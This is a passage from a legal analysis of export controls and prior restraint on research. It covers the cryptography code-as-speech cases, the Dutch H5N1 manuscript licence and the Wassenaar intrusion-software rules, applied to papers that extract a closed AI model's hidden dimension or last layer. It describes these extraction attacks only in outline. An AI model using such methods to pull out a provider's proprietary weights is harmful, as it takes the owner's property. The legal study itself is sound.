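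The NSA feared that open research would give foreign governments codes it could not break, alert them to weaknesses in the codes they already used, and endanger American codes. It was also thinking decades ahead, because some of the equipment it was designing would stay in service until 2030.

In 1981 a study group that included mathematicians, computer scientists and the NSA's general counsel recommended voluntary review as a compromise. Authors would send their manuscripts to the NSA when they submitted them to a journal. The NSA would reply promptly and explain any changes or delays it wanted, as far as it could. An author who disagreed could appeal to a five-member committee, with two members appointed by the NSA's director and three by the President's science adviser. Neither authors nor publishers would have to take part or accept the outcome. The group had considered compulsory review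 but rejected it, partly because its members had no security clearances and could not tell how much secrecy was necessary.

By 1982 the NSA had reviewed about 46 voluntarily submitted papers and raised concerns about only two, both of which it resolved with the authors. Wallerstein reports that the agency was still not fully satisfied, because the journal and the NSA reviewed a paper at the same time and a "blockbuster" result might become public before anyone could stop it. Davida, the only member of the study group to dissent, feared that voluntary review would lead to compulsory review.

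The low number of objections suggests that compulsory review would have achieved little. But the figures cover only papers that authors chose to submit, so they don't measure how many researchers avoided sensitive subjects.

### From the arms rules to the EAR

The next dispute was about software. In a letter about its rules, the State Department distinguished technical data, which it described as primarily "know-how", from cryptographic software, which it controlled as an item in its own right. That distinction is hard to apply when a researcher writes software to explain an idea.

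Daniel Bernstein developed an encryption method called Snuffle as a doctoral student at Berkeley. He described it in an academic paper and in source code, and later wrote instructions in English that closely followed the code. When he asked the State Department whether he needed a licence to publish them, it told him he needed one for each of the three. After Bernstein sued, the department conceded in June 1995 that its rules did not restrict the paper, but continued to restrict the code and the instructions.

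In December 1996, President Clinton moved control of civilian encryption exports from the State Department to the Commerce Department, which regulated them under the EAR. This did not help Bernstein much, because Commerce denied encryption software the usual exclusions for published information and fundamental research. Putting encryption code on the internet now counted as an export unless the author took steps to keep foreigners from downloading it. Code that could be exported in print without a licence needed one on a floppy disk. Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, learned that he could freely export a printed chapter of his textbook but might need a licence for the electronic version.

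The Commerce Department relaxed its rules in January 2000 to let researchers post encryption source code online without a licence, as long as they told the government where to find it. By then, two appeals courts were considering whether the earlier rules violated the First Amendment.

### The reasoning in Bernstein and Junger

In *Bernstein v. USDOJ* (1999), two of three Ninth Circuit judges held that the licensing rules were an unlawful prior restraint. A prior restraint stops speech before it happens, and American courts tolerate that much less than punishment afterwards. The majority treated source code as expression because cryptographers use it much as mathematicians use equations, to state ideas precisely and let colleagues test them. Bernstein's program, Snuffle, was a good example because he had left out an essential component, so the code could not encrypt anything on its own.

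The government argued that code differs from a recipe or a blueprint because it can directly control a computer. The judges replied that a computer cannot use source code until another program translates it into object code. They also objected that if even a slight ability to control a computer directly removed free-speech protection, the government could require licenses for ordinary speech once computers could follow spoken commands.

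The judges then examined the licensing procedure. Officials could refuse a licence whenever they thought an export was inconsistent with national security or foreign policy, a standard the judges thought hardly limited them. Officials had to decide an application within 90 days or refer it to the President, who had no deadline, and applicants could not challenge the final decision in court. Earlier Supreme Court cases required a short, fixed time limit and prompt judicial review.

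The rules applied only to exports, but they still affected Bernstein's own right to speak, which includes speaking to foreigners. An American researcher could make the same argument about sending an extraction paper to a co-author in Brazil.

The dissenting judge, Thomas Nelson, thought that exporting encryption code was more like supplying a tool than speaking, because most people want the code for encrypting things. He would still have let Bernstein argue that the rules were unconstitutional as applied to his academic work.

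The decision lasted less than five months. On September 30, 1999, the Ninth Circuit agreed to rehear the case before a larger panel and withdrew the opinion (*Bernstein v. U.S. Dept. of Justice*, 1999). The rehearing never took place because the government changed the rules first. According to Brausch's *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice* (2016), Bernstein challenged the new rules too, but a judge ruled in 2003 that he lacked standing because he had not shown the kind of injury needed to sue. The government had told the judge that it would not enforce several of the provisions Bernstein objected to.

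The Sixth Circuit went further in protecting code in *Junger v. Daley* (2000), holding that the First Amendment covers source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. The judges compared code to a musical score, which most people cannot read but musicians can. They said a court should consider what the code does when deciding how much regulation to allow. The test they described was intermediate scrutiny, which requires the government to show that a rule serves an important interest and addresses harms that are "real, not merely conjectural". They sent the case back to the lower court without applying this test or deciding whether the old or new rules were valid. The lower court first had to determine whether Junger could challenge the relaxed rules of 2000 as a whole. A third case, *Karn v. US Department of State*, had also gone back to a lower court, according to the Belfer Center's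 comparison of the three.

The researchers got most of what they wanted, mainly because the government changed its rules. No appeals court decision still in force holds that export controls on encryption code were unconstitutional.

### What binds courts today

The Supreme Court has never decided when computer code is speech, so the answer depends on where a case is brought.

| Decision | Where it binds federal courts | Position on code |
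|---|---|---|
| *Bernstein* (1999) | Nowhere | Source code is expression when cryptographers use it to share ideas |
| *Junger* (2000) | Kentucky, Michigan, Ohio and Tennessee | The First Amendment protects source code, but the government can regulate it for good reasons |
| *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001) | Connecticut, New York and Vermont | Code that programmers can understand is protected, but the government can restrict it because of what it does |
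| *Defense Distributed* (2026) | Delaware, New Jersey, Pennsylvania and the US Virgin Islands | Code is covered only if someone shows that its use is expressive |

The most recent decision, the Third Circuit's *Defense Distributed v. Attorney General of New Jersey* (2026), concerned computer files for 3D-printing guns. The judges rejected the idea that all code is speech and held that purely functional code has no First Amendment protection. They said courts should consider the kind of code, how people use it, who is communicating with whom, and why. Defense Distributed lost because its complaint did not explain what its files did or expressed. The judges also criticised *Junger*'s comparison of code with music, because a score has no purely functional use. They still found *Bernstein* "illuminating", so researchers can cite its reasoning, although no court has to follow it.

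Defense Distributed (2026) has asked the Supreme Court to take the case, arguing that the appeals courts now disagree about when code is covered. New Jersey filed its opposition on November 25, according to the Supreme Court docket (*Defense Distributed v. Jennifer Davenport*, 2026). The justices have not yet said whether they will hear the case.

The Supreme Court's older decisions on prior restraint, by contrast, bind every American court. To stop a publication on national security grounds, the government generally has to show that publishing would cause direct, immediate and irreparable harm. That standard comes from a concurring opinion in the Pentagon Papers case of 1971, in which the government failed to stop newspapers from printing a secret history of the Vietnam War.

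### A paper describing an extraction method

A paper like the one Carlini and colleagues published in 2024 has the strongest protection. It consists of prose, equations and tables, and readers have to understand it before they can use it. The State Department gave up its claim over Bernstein's paper, and even Judge Nelson noted that the encryption rules did not cover printed articles.

*Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) argues that the government should consider classifying dangerous AI research, but accepts that this would be a classic prior restraint. The government would have to show an immediate and irreparable threat. It could hardly do so for the 2024 attack, since the researchers saw no immediate practical consequences of learning a model's last layer. A faster licensing procedure with proper appeals would answer some of the objections in *Bernstein*, but the government would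 still need a strong enough reason to stop the paper. Restricting an author through a private letter like the one BIS sent Anthropic in June 2026 would be even harder to defend.

Courts occasionally stop publication. In 1979 a federal judge temporarily barred *The Progressive*, a magazine, from printing an article about the design of the hydrogen bomb, even though it drew on public sources. The injunction ended after a newspaper printed similar information. A method for inferring a chatbot's properties from its outputs is far less dangerous than a hydrogen bomb design.

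This protection is less useful to foreigners working abroad, who generally cannot claim First Amendment rights. But Americans have a right to receive information, and Mark and Scher note that courts have protected even foreign propaganda on that basis. A Swiss team's paper could therefore circulate in the United States, but the team would struggle to use the First Amendment to fight sanctions under the bills now in Congress.

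### The code that performs the extraction

If a team publishes a short program with its paper and explains each step in comments, the program would probably be protected in all three circuits with binding decisions. Other researchers will study it and run it to check the results. A packaged tool that recovers a model's last layer at the press of a button would be harder to defend, particularly under the Third Circuit's test.

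The government can still regulate code that is protected as speech. *Corley* is the closest case to model extraction on its facts, because it concerned a program that decrypted DVDs. The Second Circuit accepted that the program was partly speech but upheld a federal ban on distributing it, because the ban targeted what the program did. Congress could try a similar ban on extraction tools.

A court might strike down such a ban if it covered the code but not the paper. Under *Junger*, the government has to show that its rule would reduce the harm "in a direct and material way". A competent programmer could rewrite the 2024 attack from the published description, so controlling the program would delay a capable competitor at most briefly. An export control would also require BIS to remove extraction code from the exclusion for published information, as Commerce did for encryption in 1996. The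 exclusion reflects First Amendment values, as Harvard Law Review's essay on the Anthropic order observes, so a court would probably look closely at any new exception.

### A published size estimate

The statement that a model has a hidden dimension of about 4,096 is a factual claim in plain English. It does not make a computer do anything, so most of the argument over code does not apply to it.

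The government's best argument would draw on the Third Circuit's warning that the First Amendment does not cover every kind of information. The judges mentioned aeronautical charts, which earlier courts had treated as products because pilots rely on them as they do on a compass. Those courts had contrasted the charts with a book about mushrooms, which they considered pure expression even though readers might rely on it too. An estimate of a model's size in a research paper is much more like the book, because nobody can guide a training run with it alone and readers can dispute how the researchers reached it.

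The owner's wish to keep the number secret does not remove the protection either. In *Bartnicki v. Vopper* (2001), the Supreme Court protected people who disclosed an illegally recorded phone call about a union's pay negotiations. The comparison is imperfect because those people had not made the recording, whereas researchers obtain their estimates themselves. The ruling also depended on the call being about a public issue. An estimate that contradicts a company's public claim about its model would meet that condition more easily than one that only satisfies curiosity.

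However, the First Amendment would probably not release researchers from their promises. If a team agreed to keep a model's dimensions secret in exchange for permission to test it, a court could enforce the agreement.

### A file of recovered weights

Most scholars writing recently doubt that weights are speech. Mark and Scher expect courts to protect training algorithms, which engineers write and discuss, but not weights, which people do not use to communicate. Trevino and Nikolich (2026), in *Securing the Weights*, also consider weights mainly functional and sharing them conduct. An article in Lawfare concludes that there is no general First Amendment right to distribute weights.

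Mark and Scher support their view by comparing weights to object code, which they say the Ninth Circuit declined to protect, but the judges expressed no opinion on object code because Bernstein's case did not involve any. Weights may also have a weaker claim to protection than object code. *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (2024), a paper about copyright, points out that object code is a translation of something a person wrote, whereas nobody writes a model's weights. The paper leaves open the question of First Amendment protection and cautions that such protection may require a different level of human control than copyright does.

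Several organisations take the opposite view. The Abundance Institute's *Public Interest Comment* (2024) argues that the First Amendment limits the government's power to restrict the publication and use of open models. In another comment, quoted in the Lawfare article, a group led by the Center for Democracy and Technology and Mozilla warned that export controls on publishing weights might unconstitutionally hinder scientific dialogue. The digital rights group EFF, which supported Bernstein's challenge, argued in June 2026 that "code is still speech" and that restricting access to AI models raises the same concerns as restricting encryption did.

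The sceptics have the better argument about a complete set of weights, which most people download to run the model. EFF is right that controls on software can restrict speech. But the encryption cases were about code that people wrote and read, and the leading case is no longer valid precedent.

The argument that weights are functional is much weaker for a single recovered layer, because the layer cannot run as a model. Neither side has said much about this case. A team would publish the layer as evidence, so that other researchers could check the result or test whether two services use the same model. Under the Third Circuit's approach, this purpose and audience should count in the team's favour. The file would resemble the table of measurements behind a physics paper, which is also unreadable without a computer.

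A court might still let the government control the recovered layer, because the paper can explain the method without it and most of the scientific discussion would remain intact. But the government would have to identify a real harm, which would be difficult for a fragment that no one can run. Its case would become stronger as researchers recovered more of the model, and a team that recovered all the weights would be in much the same position as someone distributing a stolen model.

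### How far the comparison with cryptography goes

Cryptanalysis, the study of how to break codes, is the closest parallel to extraction research. Cryptanalysts expose weaknesses in systems that people already use, and an extraction paper shows that an interface leaks more than its owner intended. Publishing in either field helps attackers until someone fixes the weakness, but also warns users that they are at risk. Wallerstein noted in 1982 that too much secrecy in cryptography could harm national security, because American businesses needed strong encryption to prevent fraud and sabotage.

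The comparison fails when a paper reveals one company's secret. Nobody owned the mathematics in the cryptography disputes, and the government objected that foreigners would learn a general technique. A recovered layer belongs to a particular model, which its owner may have spent a great deal to develop. Cryptographers also design systems to remain secure when everyone knows the method, as long as the key is secret, and users can replace a leaked key. A provider can fix the flaw in its API, but it cannot change the size of a model it has already trained.

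This gives the model's owner a better claim to secrecy than the NSA had over academic mathematics. The government still has no better grounds for censoring the paper, because commercial loss is not the kind of immediate danger that justifies a prior restraint. The owner can instead sue over its contract or trade secrets.

Voluntary government review would also work less well than it did in 1981. Wallerstein attributed its success partly to the small size of the field, which had a few dozen researchers and fewer than 100 papers a year, and partly to the NSA's expertise. Few people study extraction either, but they can now do so without belonging to a small community of colleagues. Li's AI agents, for example, produced a paper in only days. The provider usually knows better than any agency whether a result is correct and how much damage it could do, and it already receives advance notice under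 coordinated disclosure.

If the government revived the system, researchers could take part without losing the EAR's fundamental research exclusion, provided they remained free to ignore the advice. A compulsory wait like the one in Adleman's grant might make them lose the exclusion. Such a condition could affect extraction research directly, since federal money helped pay for NightVision.

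## The Dutch export licence for a bird flu paper

In 2012, the Dutch government required Ron Fouchier, a virologist at the Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam, to obtain a licence before sending a manuscript to the American journal *Science*, because it treated sending the manuscript as an export. Fouchier's group had found that H5N1 bird flu could become able to spread through the air between mammals. In the cryptography disputes, by contrast, the State Department eventually conceded that Daniel Bernstein's academic paper did not need a licence.

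### How a manuscript became a controlled export

The government relied on the EU's dual-use regulation, then Regulation 428/2009, which requires a licence for exporting listed items from the EU. The entries for pathogens come from the Australia Group, an association of countries that coordinate controls on materials for chemical and biological weapons. H5N1 was on the list, and a separate entry covered the technology for developing or producing listed viruses. Technology includes technical information such as formulae, tables and manuals. Charatsis explains in *Setting the Publication of «Dual-use Research» Under the Export Authorisation Process* that sending controlled methods or data abroad requires a licence even if the author has good intentions and only wants to publish them.

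The regulation has two exemptions that matter to researchers. One is for information in the public domain, which the regulation defines in nearly the same words as the US exclusion for published information. The other is for basic scientific research, which it defines as work done mainly to learn about the fundamental principles of phenomena or observable facts, and "not primarily directed towards a specific practical aim or objective".

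The study first caused alarm in the United States, whose National Institutes of Health had paid for it. In December 2011 an American biosecurity advisory board made a non-binding recommendation to remove details that could help someone misuse the work. The Dutch government, however, had a rule it could enforce.

Henk Bleker, the state secretary responsible for export licences, explained the government's position to the lower house of parliament on March 8, 2012. According to the record of the debate, Tweede Kamer's *Vogelpestcrisis (Aviaire influenza)* (2012), he said that sending the paper to *Science* was plainly an export from the EU. For the time being, he would also treat publication in a Dutch or other European journal as an export, because people outside the EU would read it. He had discussed this with German and British colleagues, among others, and acknowledged that opinions differed.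 Another politician, Henk Jan Ormel, said that on this view a scientist would need a licence to publish in the *Barneveldse Krant*, a local newspaper.

Bleker had already licensed one disclosure, for a World Health Organization meeting in February. The researchers could share the information with 19 people whose names and positions the government knew, and had to collect any material at the end, while a Dutch official supervised. Export licences work well for this kind of disclosure but much less well for a journal article, because officials normally check who will receive an item and how they will use it. Anyone can read an article, so officials can really only decide whether the whole world should have the information.

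In April, Fouchier said he would submit the paper without a licence, to avoid setting a precedent. He expected the First Amendment to protect *Science* once it had the manuscript. The ministry replied that he could face up to six years in prison and a fine of $102,000, according to CIDRAP News' *Fouchier plans to flout Dutch export law, publish H5N1 study* (2012). In a second debate, recorded in Tweede Kamer's *VAO vogelgrieponderzoek Erasmus MC* (2012), an opposition politician called the licence requirement scientific censorship. Bleker answered that publication was not banned, but exporting the manuscript required a licence.

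Fouchier applied under protest on April 24, the day after the government met 30 experts to discuss the risks and benefits, and received the licence three days later. By then the American board, which had no power to stop publication, had changed its mind and recommended publishing his paper by 12 votes to 6. Dutch law did give Bleker that power. His letter to parliament, *Vogelpestcrisis (Aviaire influenza)* (2012), lists the board's advice and the US government's acceptance of it among his considerations. The paper appeared in June.

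### What the two courts decided

The medical centre went to court to establish that it had never needed the licence. Fouchier argued that the study was basic research because it investigated the general principles of how flu spreads through the air. He also argued that the work was in the public domain because his group had used published methods.

The government accepted that the study's overall aim might be fundamental but said its individual stages had practical objectives. It also said that publishing a method does not put every result later obtained with it in the public domain. Leading journals would hardly have wanted the results if they had not been new.

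In September 2013 the district court in Haarlem agreed with the government. It held that making the virus airborne was "a practical goal", in the words of CIDRAP News' *Dutch court affirms limit on publishing H5N1 findings*, and that scientists have no right to decide for themselves whether their work is basic research. The judges read the exemptions narrowly because the regulation's main purpose is to prevent the spread of weapons of mass destruction. They accepted that licensing could delay science but gave security priority. Fouchier also objected that no other EU country would have required a licence, but the judges dismissed this as hypothetical.

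The court's test leaves very little of the exemption, because most experiments try to make something happen and a court can find a practical goal in nearly all of them. Charatsis traces the EU's definition to an OECD manual for measuring national research spending. A definition written for that purpose is a poor basis for deciding whether someone has committed a crime. The manual also includes a category of "oriented" basic research, which scientists expect to help solve practical problems later. The H5N1 study might well fit that description, since Fouchier hoped it would help with surveillance and vaccines.

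In July 2015 the appeal court in Amsterdam annulled the district court's judgment on procedural grounds. It reasoned that an appeal must be able to improve the appellant's position. Fouchier already had a licence without conditions and had lost nothing except legal fees, and wanting guidance for future cases was not a sufficient reason to sue. The government should therefore not have considered his original objection, and the district court should not have heard the case.

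The appeal court did not decide whether the study was basic research or whether the government could require a licence for a manuscript. As far as Koos van der Bruggen knows, neither court addressed publication in a European journal. Van der Bruggen, a political scientist who worked on the Dutch academy's code of conduct for biosecurity, discusses the case in *Understanding the Dutch export licence requirement for publishing life science research* (Arms Control Law, 2015).

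The government still believed that the litigation had vindicated its approach. In a written answer to parliament, *Aanhangsel van de Handelingen* (Ziengs and Schippers, 2015), the health minister said that the ruling left the export control system intact and that researchers had to check before publishing whether they needed a licence. The ruling did leave the system intact, but it also set aside the only judgment that had approved the government's interpretation.

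Van der Bruggen thinks another researcher could bring the question back to court, either after being refused a licence or instead of applying for one. The second route could delay publication for years. If the government grants every licence quickly, it may never have to defend the requirement.

### Permission before publication

Under the US rules, intending to publish research helps to free it from export control. Under the Dutch interpretation of the EU rules, the information was controlled until someone published it, so the paper's author needed permission to publish. The public-domain exemption protected only later readers.

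| | US export rules (EAR) | Dutch reading of the EU rules |
|---|---|---|
| Intention to publish | Helps to free the results from control | Does not free the results from control |
| Applied research | Can qualify as fundamental research | Does not qualify as basic research |
| Promise to keep a result secret | Can end the exclusion | Is not part of the definition |

Charatsis concludes that the Dutch paper and a similar H5N1 paper by an American-led team would both have qualified as fundamental research in the United States. He also sees a weakness in the American approach, because a company's wish to keep a result secret is a poor guide to whether the result is dangerous, and an academic can freely publish a dangerous discovery.

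The EU definition helps people who study closed models because it concerns the purpose of the research, so a team that agrees to wait 90 days while a provider fixes a flaw does not lose the exemption merely by agreeing. But this may depend on the country. Charatsis reports that Germany and the United Kingdom, then in the EU, had applied the exemption by distinguishing proprietary research from publicly available research, much as the United States does. A team with members in Rotterdam and Munich could thus get different answers about the same paper. The Dutch courts could have asked the EU's Court of Justice for an interpretation binding on every member state, but the case ended without one.

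### A European extraction paper under the present rules

Regulation 2021/821 replaced the older regulation in September 2021 and kept both definitions. Its definition of an export includes making controlled technology available electronically to people outside the EU, so posting a paper on a public website can count as an export.

The EU's control list, as updated in November 2025, has no entry for the weights of AI models. The update added quantum computers, some chipmaking equipment and advanced computing chips. An older entry covers "neural computers" and refers to their weights, but the term means hardware built to imitate neurons. A team in Rotterdam could therefore publish an estimate of a closed model's size, or its recovered last layer, without an export licence.

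If that changes, the team should not count on the basic research exemption, because recovering the last layer of a particular company's model is as practical a goal as making a virus airborne. The argument about published methods would probably fail too, because the recovered numbers are new, even though the mathematics is in textbooks and any customer can buy the model's answers. A paper that only proved how a model's hidden dimension limits its outputs would have a much better claim to be basic research. An estimate of one commercial model's size falls between the two, because it establishes an observable fact but often has a practical purpose, such as checking a provider's claims.

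The regulation also has catch-all clauses, which let governments control unlisted items. Under Article 4, an exporter needs a licence if the authorities say that an item is or may be intended for weapons of mass destruction, or for a military end-use in a country under an arms embargo. The regulation defines military end-use fairly narrowly, roughly as making or maintaining military equipment. A fragment of a chatbot's weights is unlikely to be useful for either. Article 5 is even less relevant to this research, since it covers unlisted covert surveillance tools that may be intended for repression or serious human rights violations.

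Article 9 is more likely to matter. It lets a member state impose its own controls on unlisted items for reasons of public security or human rights, and the Netherlands has used it for chipmaking equipment. The Dutch government could use the same power to control the weights of advanced models. If it defined weights as broadly as the former US entry did, and kept to its 2012 reading of the law, a Dutch team would need permission before sending a recovered layer to an American journal. The team could still send a size estimate without permission unless the government also controlled information about how a model is built.

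In 2021 the European Commission issued guidance on how universities can check their research for controlled items. It uses technology readiness levels to help them recognise basic research, which belongs at the bottom of this nine-step scale. The scale starts with observing basic principles and ends with a system proven in real use. An attack that already works on a commercial API would score much higher than basic research, so the guidance gives the Rotterdam team little support for calling its work basic research. The guidance is not binding, however, and the scale was designed to measure how close a technology is to use, not how dangerous it would be to publish.

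### Was the licence a good way to review the paper?

The government had a serious reason to want a review. In a written answer in 2015, it called a biological attack unlikely, partly because an effective weapon is very hard to make, but said the consequences could be enormous. The experts at the WHO meeting had favoured full publication, but, as ministers pointed out in a letter to the Tweede Kamer in March 2012, none of them specialised in security or weapons proliferation. It was reasonable to consult such specialists before publication, which could not be undone.

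The scientists' strongest practical objection was the amount of work licensing would create. The European Society for Virology estimated that Dutch scientists alone publish about 100 papers a year containing information on listed pathogens. The law is also unclear about who has to apply. An author may send a paper to an editor in one country, who sends it to reviewers in two others. Charatsis finds that the regulation does not make clear whether the author, the editor or both are responsible, or how many licences they need.

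A list is also a crude way to find dangerous papers, because it can require licences for many harmless papers about old threats and miss a dangerous paper about a new one. Fouchier pointed out in 2013 that the ruling did not affect his plans for research on H7N9, another bird flu virus, because H7N9 was not on the list. Ormel, who wanted more oversight, made a similar point about newly created viruses.

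The complaint about delay is weaker, at least in this case. The licence itself took three days. Most of the wait came from the American board's first recommendation, the researchers' voluntary pause and the search for an international consensus. But an unknown researcher might wait longer than Fouchier, who had friends and critics in several governments and the attention of the world's press.

The licence came too late to be a good safeguard. By the time Fouchier needed it, he had finished the work and announced the main result at a conference in Malta. In a letter of October 2015, Tweede Kamer's *Vogelpestcrisis (Aviaire influenza)* (2015), the government called the licence the only legal means of preventing publication and admitted that it did not provide for an assessment at an early stage.

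The Dutch academy of sciences had proposed an independent committee that could advise researchers from the start of a project. The government declined to create one and chose to rely on universities' own safety officers, a biosecurity office and the foreign ministry. Van der Bruggen objects that the biosecurity office and the ministry are not independent, and that dual-use research raises questions beyond export control. The academy told Erasmus Magazine that there was "the same uncertainty as before".

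The academy's proposal was better because early advice lets researchers change an experiment or plan how to report it. An official who first sees the finished manuscript can do little except allow, delay or refuse publication. A similar adviser could help teams that study closed models, but compulsory review is much harder to justify for them than it was for H5N1 research, because learning a chatbot's hidden dimension carries no risk of a pandemic.

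## Export controls on intrusion software

In 2013 a group of governments agreed to control exports of some tools and knowledge used to break into computers. They wanted to restrain companies that sold spyware to repressive governments, but the wording also seemed to cover much ordinary work of finding and fixing security flaws. More than eight years passed before the United States enforced a version that most security researchers could work under.

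### The Wassenaar Arrangement and its 2013 entries

The Wassenaar Arrangement is a group of countries that keep common lists of weapons and dual-use items to control. In 2015 it had 41 members, including the United States, Russia and most EU countries. The members change the lists by consensus every December, and each government then writes the changes into its own law.

The entries on "intrusion software" came from French and British proposals, according to the Export Compliance Training Institute. An article in Just Security gives FinFisher as an example of what the drafters had in mind. Its maker marketed it to secret police agencies as a way to covertly install spyware on people's computers.

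BIS's *Wassenaar Arrangement 2013 Plenary Agreements Implementation* (2015) contains the agreed definition. Intrusion software is designed or modified to avoid detection by monitoring tools, such as antivirus programs, or to defeat protective countermeasures, such as isolating a program from the rest of the computer. It must also extract or modify data, change a program's "standard execution path" so that the program runs instructions from outside, or do both.

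The drafters controlled the systems that generate, operate, deliver or communicate with intrusion software, and the "technology" for developing it. They left the software itself uncontrolled because researchers need to exchange samples of it.

The control on technology caused most of the problems. To prove that a flaw is real, a researcher often writes an exploit (code that takes advantage of the flaw) that makes the vulnerable program do something harmless, such as open the Windows calculator. Bratus (2015), a computer scientist at Dartmouth College, pointed out that such an exploit changes the program's standard execution path, as spyware does. If the exploit also gets past the computer's usual protections, it counts as intrusion software, and an explanation of how to write it counts as technology for developing intrusion software. The researcher could therefore send the exploit abroad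 without a licence but might need one to explain how to write it.

### The 2015 proposal and the objections to it

In May 2015 BIS proposed to require a licence for exporting these items anywhere except Canada. It said the controlled technology included "proprietary research on the vulnerabilities and exploitation of computers". It also planned to deny licences by default for products that had or supported "zero-day" exploits, which use flaws the software's maker does not yet know about. The proposal had no general exception for companies sending items to their own offices abroad.

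Published research would have stayed outside the EAR. BIS also said that the rule would control only the information required to develop an exploit, not information about the causes of a flaw. Bratus replied that a detailed explanation of a new flaw's cause is what enables someone to exploit it.

The proposal could have interfered with reporting flaws to companies in other countries. BIS said in its FAQ that a researcher could privately send an exploit to a foreign company without a licence, but that information on how to develop the exploit might be controlled. Bratus warned that the company would then have to rediscover what the researcher already knew, and might block only the exploit it had been sent without fixing the underlying flaw. Martin and Willis (2015), objecting for Google, argued that nobody should need a licence to report a bug to get it fixed. BIS was treating a private warning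 more strictly than immediate publication, although coordinated disclosure is meant to encourage researchers to warn the company privately before they publish.

Working with foreign colleagues would also have become harder. Many of Bratus's graduate students were foreign nationals, so explaining an unpublished exploit to one of them in New Hampshire could have been a deemed export. He could not avoid this by publishing everything, because his group could study some electricity-grid devices only under confidentiality agreements. Google expected to need thousands of licences, perhaps tens of thousands, because its engineers discuss flaws across borders in emails, code reviews and meetings.

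Bratus also quotes Iván Arce, a co-founder of Core Security Technologies, on how licensing could delay defenders. An American company might want a foreign subsidiary to test 3,000 devices for a newly disclosed flaw. Getting a licence to send the testing tool could take weeks, and attackers could exploit the flaw in the meantime.

Some critics of the proposal supported controls on spyware. EFF (2015) and other civil society groups described abuses that surveillance exports had made possible and recommended ways to narrow the rule. In *US Publishes Proposed Rules Implementing 2013 Wassenaar Agreements*, Privacy International accepted that the controls were not meant to cover exploits, but found that the proposed wording lacked clear protections for research.

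### What happened to researchers

The United States never adopted the 2015 proposal, so the best-known effects on researchers come from countries that had already put the 2013 entries into law.

Hewlett-Packard withdrew its sponsorship of Mobile Pwn2Own, a phone-hacking contest planned for Tokyo in November 2015. The company said that obtaining "real-time import/export licenses" was too complex, according to SC Media's *HP pulls sponsorship of hacking contest over Wassenaar Arrangement*. The contest's organiser called this the first real research casualty of the new Wassenaar wording, but planned to hold the contest without the company (Ruiu (2015), in *PacSec (Tokyo Nov 11-12)*). *Pwn2Own loses HP as its sponsor amid new cyberweapon restrictions* (Goodin, 2015) reports him saying that Hewlett-Packard's lawyers had spent more than $1 million researching the rules.

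The withdrawal was temporary. Hewlett-Packard's contest team, the Zero Day Initiative, later became part of Trend Micro, and *Mobile Pwn2Own 2017 Returns to Tokyo* (Gorenc, 2017) announced a contest in Tokyo for November 2017. Wassenaar's members did not amend the entries until the month after the contest, so the original wording had made it legally risky and expensive but not impossible.

In Britain, Grant Willcox, a student at Northumbria University, removed exploits from the public version of his dissertation on bypassing a Microsoft security tool. He blamed both the Wassenaar Arrangement and his university's ethics board, according to The Register's *Export control laws force student to censor infosec research* (2015). The export rules exempted public information, so it is hard to know how much they contributed. But the Dutch government's view that a manuscript is controlled until it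 is published would have given a cautious university a reason to object.

### The amendments and the American rule

BIS received almost 300 comments on its proposal. It initially planned to issue a new proposal, according to Davis Wright Tremaine (2015), but the government decided to renegotiate the Wassenaar entries instead. Google had argued that this was the only way to fix the entries' scope. Renegotiation was slow because every member had to agree.

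The members of the Wassenaar Arrangement published three changes in December 2017. They narrowed the wording about operating and communicating with intrusion software to "command and control", and they exempted programs that only provide basic software updates. The third change, which matters most for research, exempts technology exchanged for "vulnerability disclosure" or "cyber incident response". In *Vulnerability disclosure and botnet takedown not to be hindered by Wassenaar Arrangement*, Grooten (2017) also saw a benefit for people who shut down botnets, which are networks of hijacked computers.

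BIS adopted the amended entries in *Information Security Controls* (2021) and began enforcing them on March 7, 2022. The rule defines vulnerability disclosure as reporting a flaw to people "responsible for conducting or coordinating remediation", or analysing it with them, to get it fixed. The exemption for such disclosure covers technology but not the tools that deliver or control intrusion software.

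BIS created a licence exception, Authorized Cybersecurity Exports (ACE), for those tools and for technology that the exemption does not cover. Exporters can use it for most destinations, but not for countries under the strictest US restrictions, such as Cuba and Iran. They generally cannot use it for government users in a longer list of countries that includes China, Russia and Israel. Private recipients in China and Russia qualify only in certain cases, for example if they are banks or are helping to fix a flaw.

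The table compares the two sets of rules for material that a researcher does not intend to publish.

| What an American researcher wants to do | 2015 proposal | Rules since March 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Send exploit code to a foreign company whose product has a flaw | No licence | No licence |
| Explain to that company how to develop the exploit | Might need a licence | No licence |
| Explain it to a private researcher in Germany | Might need a licence | No licence, under ACE |
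| Explain it to a private researcher in China who is not helping to fix the flaw | Might need a licence | Might need a licence |
| Send a tool for delivering exploits to the researcher's own company in Germany | Licence needed | No licence, under ACE |

BIS's *EAR 'cyber rule' FAQs* (2022) confirm the change for private reports to foreign companies. According to the FAQs, the exemption does not cover routine exchanges with people who are not responsible for fixing a flaw, but the fundamental research exclusion may.

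Some companies and researchers wanted a wider exemption. The final rule in the Federal Register (2022) describes a complaint that researchers also share information unrelated to fixing a particular flaw. BIS kept the definition, replying that much of this information was never controlled. Another commenter objected to having to check whether foreign researchers were working for their governments. BIS agreed that exporters would sometimes have to check, explaining that it wanted to prevent those governments from obtaining controlled items through intermediaries.

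BIS expected the 2021 rule to produce about 170 additional licence applications a year from all exporters. One commenter thought the estimated annual paperwork cost of $2,520 was far too low, but nobody offered another figure. Even if the actual number of applications were several times higher, it would be well below what Google alone had expected in 2015.

The structure of the controls still confuses people. The drafters of the 2013 amendment deliberately avoided making intrusion software itself a controlled item, but Happe, Cito and Wachter (2026) write in *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* that the amendment did so.

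### Did the controls restrain spyware companies?

There is little evidence that the controls achieved their purpose. Britain had begun controlling exports by Gamma, the company behind FinFisher, before the 2013 entries existed, according to a Privacy International statement that Access Now cites. At least one government could therefore already act against the kind of company that worried the drafters.

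Italy revoked the spyware maker Hacking Team's general export licence in 2016, and in 2023 German prosecutors charged four former FinFisher managers with selling surveillance software to Turkey without a licence. These cases suggest that authorities can use licensing rules to act against spyware companies, but the cases do not show that repressive governments obtained less spyware, since buyers could turn to other suppliers.

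In November 2021 BIS added NSO Group, an Israeli spyware company, to the Entity List. This was better targeted than a control on exploit technology, because it affected one company and the people who dealt with it rather than everyone who knew how to write an exploit.

### An exemption for reporting extraction weaknesses

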